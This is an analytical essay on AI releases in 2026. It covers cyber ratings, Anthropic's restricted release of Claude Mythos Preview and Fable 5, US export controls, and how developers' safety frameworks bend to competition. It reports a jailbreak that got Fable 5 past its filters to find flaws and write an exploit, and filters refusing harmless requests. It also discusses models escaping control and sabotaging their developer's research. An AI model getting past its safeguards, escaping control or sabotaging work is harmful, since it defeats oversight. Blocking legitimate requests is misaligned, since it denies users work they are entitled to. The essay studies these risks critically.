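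OpenAI released GPT-6.2 more widely than its cyber rating might suggest. Rojas reported that on November 17 the company opened both models, Astra and Sol, to developers and to subscribers on its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI built for everyday use and sells at a quarter of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, is also rated Critical for cyber. OpenAI had first found this ability in its most powerful model, and it took 75 days to reach the cheaper one.

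OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra a week after Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to the public, but there is no sign that OpenAI brought the launch forward in response. AISI had tested the model with its safeguards off from November 10 to 13, just before the launch, and published the results two weeks after the launch.

Those results include a change that OpenAI's rating could not register. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median time and cost of a successful attack:

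| | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The cost fell by 61% from one version to the next, and the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Cheaper attacks let an attacker try more targets for the same money, and faster ones leave defenders less time to notice. But both models are rated Critical, the framework's highest level. OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards when GPT-5.3-Codex reached High and again when Astra reached Critical. Further improvements in hacking will not trigger another such requirement unless the company adds a higher level.

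## Holding back Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's safety framework had no capability threshold for cyberattacks that would have required the company to hold back a model. Even so, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it wrote that it did not plan to make the model generally available, and offered it to a limited group of organisations that build or maintain important software. Two months later it released a successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public, but the US government forced it to restrict the model after three days.

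### Who got Mythos Preview, and why

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme that gave the partners access, sets out the reasons. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

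The same ability can serve an attacker or a defender, so it matters who gets it first. If defenders can search their own software and fix what they find, fewer flaws will remain when attackers get an equally good model. Anthropic expected attackers to have one soon and wanted to give defenders a head start.

The eleven launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the device maker Apple, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, which added to their head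 start.

By June 2, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations to the project from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking them, reporting them and getting patches installed, which depends on people and organisations that a better model can only partly speed up. The number of flaws found therefore overstates how much safer the partners' software had become.

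Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would eventually need such tools. About 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of that total, had them or were about to get them.

### Fable 5 and its broad filters

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 one week later, on June 9.

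Anthropic had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise. For Fable 5, it gave up much of the precision by setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This left the public with the model's other abilities but little of its hacking skill. Anthropic gave a small number of Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. To get Fable 5's safeguards ready, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch.

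An Anthropic representative told Fortune (2026) that the company had wanted to make the model available "as soon as we could", even though it knew the filters would block some harmless requests, and that it would improve them after launch. Anthropic took the same approach to biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

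If competition hurried this launch, it mainly harmed customers whose legitimate requests Fable 5 refused. That is less worrying than a company skipping tests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, two governments and several private groups had spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

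### The June 12 directive

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to immediately suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The government issued the order under its export-control powers, which limit what technology foreigners may receive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

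The letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this was dangerous. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities when the company repeated the work with them. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit. Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its filters blocked as a precaution. It warned that applying the government's standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because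 none can prevent every narrow jailbreak.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the report and access to the same models could repeat the comparison. The government may also have known something it did not share. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China could reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but notes that this rests on anonymous sources.

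On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refused more harmless programming requests.

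The order had concerned foreign nationals, but Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the government's concerns about foreign access. The 18 days of controls produced one better filter and closer cooperation with the government. If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, the controls did little to keep hacking ability from attackers.

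### GPT-5.6 and the White House plan

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, under similar restrictions on June 26. About 20 companies received access, and the government had to approve each one. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected limits this severe. OpenAI rated the model below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so its own framework would have allowed a wider launch.

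OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest route to a general release, but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it also kept the best tools from defenders. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model broadly 13 days later, on July 9.

In both cases the government acted before it had a settled procedure. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that called for one within 60 days. Competition had already weakened the order. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) recounts that the president pulled an earlier draft on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. That draft would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to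 90 days before release, while the signed order allows up to 30.

The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review as follows:

- The government develops a classified test of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
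- If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer. Thirty days is more than half of OpenAI's 56-day average between numbered versions, although a company could run the review alongside its own final tests. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. But the government used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the order, so a developer deciding whether to volunteer knows that officials have other ways to stop a release. In October, the legal commentator Conner (2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

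On August 4, the White House showed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft a draft of its framework for testing AI models, which it did not plan to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The administration finalised the framework that month, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the government treats competitors alike, or what a developer must show to pass.

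### How long the advantage lasted

On June 2 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, but one rival came close to matching it less than four weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Mythos Preview's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | 63 |
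| June 12 | Government restricts both models | 66 |
| June 26 | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol and reports a score competitive with Mythos Preview's on ExploitBench | 80 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | 85 |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | 93 |

On ExploitBench, the test based on known flaws in Chrome, GPT-5.6 Sol needed about a third as much output text as Mythos Preview. This suggests that Anthropic's lead over its closest rival lasted at most 80 days, but one test is weak evidence. The flaws may also have been in both models' training data, as OpenAI later suspected for Astra. In other trials, GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws in Chromium and Firefox but did not build a complete working attack by itself. Anthropic's forecast was also about many companies, so a single early rival doesn't refute it.

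Defenders care more about when a comparable open-weight model is released than about when GPT-5.6 launched. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with filters and monitoring, so its launch did not give every attacker the equivalent of an unrestricted Mythos Preview. An open-weight model would come much closer to doing so, because anyone can download its weights, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it afterwards.

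Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. At that lag, an open-weight model would match a closed model from April 7 in early August. Epoch's average gap in score, 8 points, suggests a longer wait. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, until early November. The lag for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 was between these two estimates. It scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out on April 20, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level.

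Even November may be too early. Epoch's average covers public models, and Mythos Preview was stronger at hacking than anything Anthropic was selling. If OpenAI publicly reached Mythos Preview's level on July 9, and open-weight developers trail the public frontier by four months, they would match it around November 9. A seven-month lag would put the date in February 2027. These estimates also assume that open-weight models improve at hacking as fast as they do in general. Epoch's index can't show whether they do, because it combines many kinds of test. On June 30, Axios described China as moving closer to a Mythos competitor, which implies that it did not yet have one.

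Holding the model back therefore probably gave Glasswing partners between four and ten months before attackers could freely use something comparable. Anthropic could not have extended that period much by itself, because it depended on how fast others improved, but it could decide how many defenders had access during that time. It opened its most capable models to any security professional who qualified for one of three levels of access on October 6, six months after the first announcement, so some of the people who most needed the head start may have got little of it.

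### The summer releases and Google's delay

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out the same summer as xAI's Grok 4.5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. In mid-August, Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) still described a "flurry of new models" from American and Chinese companies.

The government helped create the close timing that makes these releases look like a race. Fable 5 first came out 17 days before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6. After the restrictions, Fable 5's return and GPT-5.6's public release were eight days apart. OpenAI was already showing GPT-5.6 to officials in late May, so it did not build the model in response to Fable 5, though Fable 5 may have influenced its choice of launch date. There is no evidence that OpenAI hurried to take advantage of Fable 5's absence, and the government's limits would have made that difficult.

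Companies then stopped releasing the most capable models for a while. On August 19, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake. OpenAI was holding back Astra at the time. The six weeks since GPT-5.6 were not an unusually long gap for OpenAI, but they show that a burst of releases need not continue at the same pace.

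Google did not release its largest model during the burst. When it released Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, it wrote that it looked forward to rolling out the more powerful Gemini 3.5 Pro "next month", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*, but it did not do so in June. Google was trying to improve the model's programming, and new training data in late June gave disappointing results, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*. The model was still unreleased on September 3, 65 days after the end of June, according to Shao (2026), *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. By then Google's newest Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was more than six months old.

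Outlook Business' *Google delays Gemini 3.5 Pro release over coding issues* reports that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell nearly 3% after news of the delay, and that engineers were frustrated at the prospect of losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. But Google kept competing and announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October.

Google waited for at least two months, so the claim that no developer can wait is overstated. Competition was probably part of the reason for the delay, because a model that was worse at programming than its rivals would have won few customers. This doesn't prove that a company could wait as long for safety. Google expected the extra time to make its product more attractive, whereas safety testing may only produce a later launch and stricter filters. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google can also rely on income from its other businesses.

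Anthropic's case is the better test, since it held back Mythos Preview because of the danger. It kept selling other models and released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Google likewise had its Flash models. Both companies could delay their strongest model because they had something else to offer, so neither case shows what would happen to a developer that stopped releasing anything new. In November, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models, which is a harder test.

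### Marketing and the concentration of power

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it. Mythos Preview's announcement reached Anthropic's future customers, and the launch partners included some of the world's largest companies. Anthropic planned to charge participants about four to five times what OpenAI later charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* asks whether the later two-tier release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a responsible standard or "a commercially driven illusion of safety". Siegler lists other cynical explanations for AI companies' restraint that summer. The companies may have been short of computing power, trying to control spending before going public, or trying to keep out competitors.

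But outsiders could check Anthropic's central claim, which was about flaws in real software. The developers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux patched the flaws Anthropic described. For some flaws that were not yet fixed, the company published a cryptographic hash, a code computed from a description of the flaw. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the description has not been altered. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, was persuaded on the first day, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

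The restriction could be both good publicity and justified by the danger, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each mattered. This may not be a serious problem for safety, because if customers reward a company for being careful, competition makes it easier to hold a model back. The publicity becomes harmful if a company exaggerates a danger, or if buyers reward the announcement without caring whether the restriction works. The Machine Herald (2026) relayed a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos despite the limits.

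The worry about power is more convincing. Anthropic decided which companies could use the best available tool for finding flaws, and it began with many that were already dominant. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop AI models, so Anthropic was sharing its model with competitors while smaller developers had no access. Small firms outside the programme had to defend themselves with weaker tools.

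Anthropic answered that it chose partners by how many people an attack on their software would hurt. It estimated that number at more than 100 million for most of the organisations it added in June. Fixing a flaw in Linux or a major browser also protects everyone who uses that software, including people without access to the model. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* emphasises the help for volunteers who maintain open-source software, who could apply for access. But the $4 million in donations was small compared with the $100 million in usage credits, and checking and fixing flaws requires people's time more than access to a model.

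Government vetting could concentrate power further. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, September 2026) pointed out that the large companies had seen the White House rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. Knowing what the government will test lets a company prepare, which could save it weeks. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls for a legal power for the government to block dangerous models, based on testing by qualified outsiders and protected against political favouritism. Published rules would also help smaller developers, though mandatory testing would cost them proportionally more.

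The White House plan favours open developers in one respect. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the plan would not cover open-weight models. At the time, these were still less capable than the best American models, and Epoch estimates the gap at about four months. The government would spend up to 30 days reviewing a closed model, which its developer could still restrict or withdraw after release. A few months later, an equally capable open-weight model, which nobody could recall, might come out with no review.

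## Safety rules rewritten as models approached them

Developers write their own safety frameworks and can change them. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and Anthropic its policy in February 2026. Both companies now make some promises depend on what rivals do. Anthropic revised its capability threshold for AI-accelerated research three times in 2026 before announcing in November that it had met the threshold.

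Competition can affect safety by leading a company to lower the standard its models have to meet, even if no company moves a launch date or drops a test.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

A competitor clause is a passage in a safety framework that lets a developer adjust its safeguards because of what rivals do. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had none. The clause it added in April 2025 applies if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reproduce its conditions:

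- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose a rival drops its safeguards and OpenAI lowers its own to just above the rival's. If the rival followed the same rule, it couldn't use OpenAI's move to justify going lower still, because OpenAI would remain the more careful of the two. But standards could still fall a long way, to just above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

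Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 explicitly or implicitly compared their models' risks with those of rivals' models.

| Developer | Reference to other companies' models, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards under the four conditions above |
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
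| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools |

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September. Microsoft and Amazon only describe how they measure risk and don't explicitly allow themselves to lower their safety standards.

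In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve companies it surveyed had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. The nine included all six developers in the table, and the eight included all of them except Amazon. So most of the companies that had said they would stop in some circumstances had also left themselves some room to take rivals into account.

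### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closest to an unconditional promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

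Anthropic's safety rules always included an exception, which in 2023 it reserved for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. It promised to consult the government before using the exception. In October 2024 it widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

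Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the general promise, which made the exception unnecessary. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting the industry-wide standard unilaterally.

| | Policy of May 2025 | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy the model | Assess the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it |
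| If a rival has weaker safeguards | Might lower its own | Does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone |
| When Anthropic promises to delay | Until the required safeguards are in place | Only in two situations that depend on rivals |

Both promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

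Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, or if Anthropic can't tell how good the rival's safeguards are. People who worry about a race have this situation in mind, and it is realistic, since OpenAI came close to matching Claude Mythos Preview on one test within 80 days. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations too, and under the current text it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, which leaves the decision to the company's judgment at the time.

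The conditional promise makes cooperation more attractive than the old one did, because a rival that demonstrates strong safety measures can help bind Anthropic to the same standard. But a single developer that publishes little about its safeguards can prevent the promise from applying, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of its close competitors.

Anthropic must now also publish Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public but non-binding goals. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models pose a high risk anyway, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. GovAI reacted rather negatively at first but stressed that Anthropic was not lowering any existing safeguards.

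### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting its safety rules. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

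Anthropic also complained that the US government had made little progress on AI safety and was putting competitiveness first. It doubted that it could provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND has described its highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easier requirements for its higher tiers and met them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

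Competition was also part of the explanation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This is more direct evidence of motive than exists for most releases. But Anthropic changed its promises before competition had forced it to choose between honoring them and keeping up with competitors. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, "has not yet arisen".

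Some critics saw the change as a broken commitment. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had invited the commenter to hold it accountable. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders no longer give any weight to AI companies' safety promises.

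The critics have a strong point about trust. People rely on a promise to pause because it is supposed to hold when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise partly because pausing might become expensive. But if the company was never going to stop while rivals continued, the old wording gave people false assurance, and they are better off knowing the company's actual position.

### The case for allowing for competitors

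Anthropic's main argument is that total risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace of development. The company that paused also loses revenue, access to the newest models for safety research, and influence over regulation.

If an attacker can already get dangerous help from an unfiltered model, the attacker loses almost nothing when a company withdraws an equally capable model with good filters. The company's ordinary customers lose a useful product, and some may move to the unfiltered model. A company that stops alone could therefore leave the world slightly worse off.

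This is a good argument against an unconditional pause, but a weaker one for lowering safeguards. In the example, the company does little harm by staying on the market because its filters work. It could keep selling with those filters in place. To justify weaker filters, it would also have to show that the current ones have large drawbacks and prevent little harm. The drawbacks can be real, as Anthropic's customers found when Claude Fable 5 refused harmless requests, but a company under competitive pressure is likely to overestimate them.

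### When "no added risk" is false

OpenAI's clause depends on the judgment that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Williams and colleagues explain why this judgment could easily be wrong.

To justify lowering its safeguards because of a rival, a company would first have to establish that the rival's model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic could not establish this for its own Claude Opus 4, and it knows much less about other companies' models. The company would then have to show that the rival's safeguards were weaker, although companies often keep safeguards secret for security reasons. If it overestimates the rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards, lowering its own will seem more acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models at least once, which could help, but the frameworks don't explain how a company would make the comparison.

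Even with perfect information, the effect on total risk varies with the kind of harm:

- **Accidents.** A model can harm users without anyone intending it, for example by giving bad medical advice. Suppose a model with weak safeguards seriously harms one user in a million. A company with 100 million users would harm 100 people. If a second company with 100 million different users lowers its safeguards to match, the total rises to 200.
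- **Misuse.** The total stays the same only if attackers know about the weaker model and can easily switch to it. They must also gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues think this last condition is unlikely to hold, because one model may be good at a step that the other handles badly.
- **Loss of control.** If each of two unsafe models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. With six such models it is almost 6%. Escaped models might also help one another.

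The claim of no added risk is therefore most plausible for misuse by a well-informed attacker who already has an equally capable model. It is least plausible for accidents and loss of control, because each additional model or user can increase the danger.

Williams and colleagues also describe two ways competitor clauses could erode standards across the industry. One is a sudden collapse, in which a company abandons its safeguards and several others lower theirs at the same time to avoid a disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone.

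The slower route is the "boiling frog" effect, named after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. Each company makes a change that adds only a little risk, and each can defend its own decision. If six companies in turn each raise the total risk by 5%, the result is 1.05⁶, or about 1.34 times the original, even though nobody approved a 34% increase. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival wouldn't prevent this, because the increase comes from many small steps that each seem acceptable.

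In 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report, but OpenAI and Google still added biology safeguards to their own models within a month. One careless launch therefore doesn't always lead other developers to lower their standards. A single case can't rule out that danger, especially since xAI had fewer safety promises to abandon and later described filters of its own.

Companies also have reasons to avoid using the clauses. Customers may trust a careful company more. And if a company recognises a danger, adds safeguards and later removes them because a rival has none, it would have difficulty convincing a court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards by arguing that a competitor had more fatal crashes.

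### A changing test for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is meant to catch the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development dramatically. The company has defined that point in several ways:

| Date | Definition |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating the growth of AI |
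| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 | Models that could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or progress at double the earlier pace, observed or expected, plausibly because of automation |

In February, Anthropic's test was based on what a single model could do. By July, after another revision in April, it also covered how fast the company's models were improving as a group. The basis for comparison changed too. To meet the test in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the pace of improvement must be double the fastest pace the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be double the pace the company would expect without that help.

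A good reason to stop using 2018–2024 as the baseline was that a simple comparison with those years could have counted gains from a new training method as the result of automated research. Progress on Epoch AI's index had already sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic was fairly confident that AI assistance had not caused its own speed-up in 2025. But the new baseline also makes the threshold harder to reach if progress without AI has already sped up.

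In July Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, a chip shortage might halve the pace of progress while AI tools double it, leaving the overall pace unchanged even though AI has made research twice as productive. Anthropic reasoned that progress might then continue at a constant pace, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of self-reinforcing acceleration.

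Other wording made the threshold easier to reach. An expected doubling is enough, so the company doesn't have to wait until the acceleration shows up in its models. The revisions therefore don't all favour Anthropic, but they make it hard to compare its judgments over time, since a model that passed in February met a different standard from one that passed in August.

### How Anthropic ruled the threshold out

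By late 2025, Anthropic's tests of research ability were becoming too easy to show how capable its models were. *wunan's shortform* quotes a critic who complained that the model scored near the maximum on all the tests in one system card, apparently the one for Claude Opus 4.5. In a staff survey, heavy users estimated their own speed-up at a median of two times and a mean of more than three.

Even if researchers work twice as fast, as the survey's median of two suggests, the company's models may improve much less than twice as fast, because experiments still need computing power. Earlier work by METR had also suggested that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from spring 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year, rising to 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic. The survey was therefore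 weak evidence either way about whether the threshold had been reached.

Anthropic relied on a similar survey in February 2026 when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold. It also used internal research tests and monitored its own work for signs of acceleration. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers entirely.

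METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which Anthropic had shared with the reviewers for other work. Anthropic had reached its conclusion partly by observing its own research, and readers of the public report had to take those observations on trust.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview made it harder to rule out that models had reached the threshold. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, it completed two of three AI-research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours. The post extrapolated a time horizon of 87 hours from other results, but that estimate is probably too high because it is well above METR's own range for an early version.

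Anthropic also tracked its models on AECI, its own version of Epoch's index. The best Claude models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of progress at the old pace. But one model above the trend could be an exceptional success rather than the start of faster progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was only one point above the trend, within the normal variation. That result is not strong evidence against acceleration, because Mythos Preview had had little time to influence Opus 4.7's development.

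By August, Anthropic was no longer arguing that AI had little effect on its pace. In the public version of its Risk Report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two.

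METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and it criticised Anthropic's public version for understating the speed-up. The public wording, "less than two", was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined 1.3. "About two" would have been more informative, since nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR objected more to Anthropic's presentation than to its verdict. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July 15.

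The same report also covered the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that this risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. If they are right, the reassurance weakens as the models get better at research, which is the trend the threshold is meant to track.

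### METR's estimate in November 2026

METR published a much closer examination on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

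METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence came from AECI:

| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

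The threshold of two is well inside the confidence interval, so on this evidence alone the accurate description would be "not ruled out", even though the best estimate is very close to a doubling.

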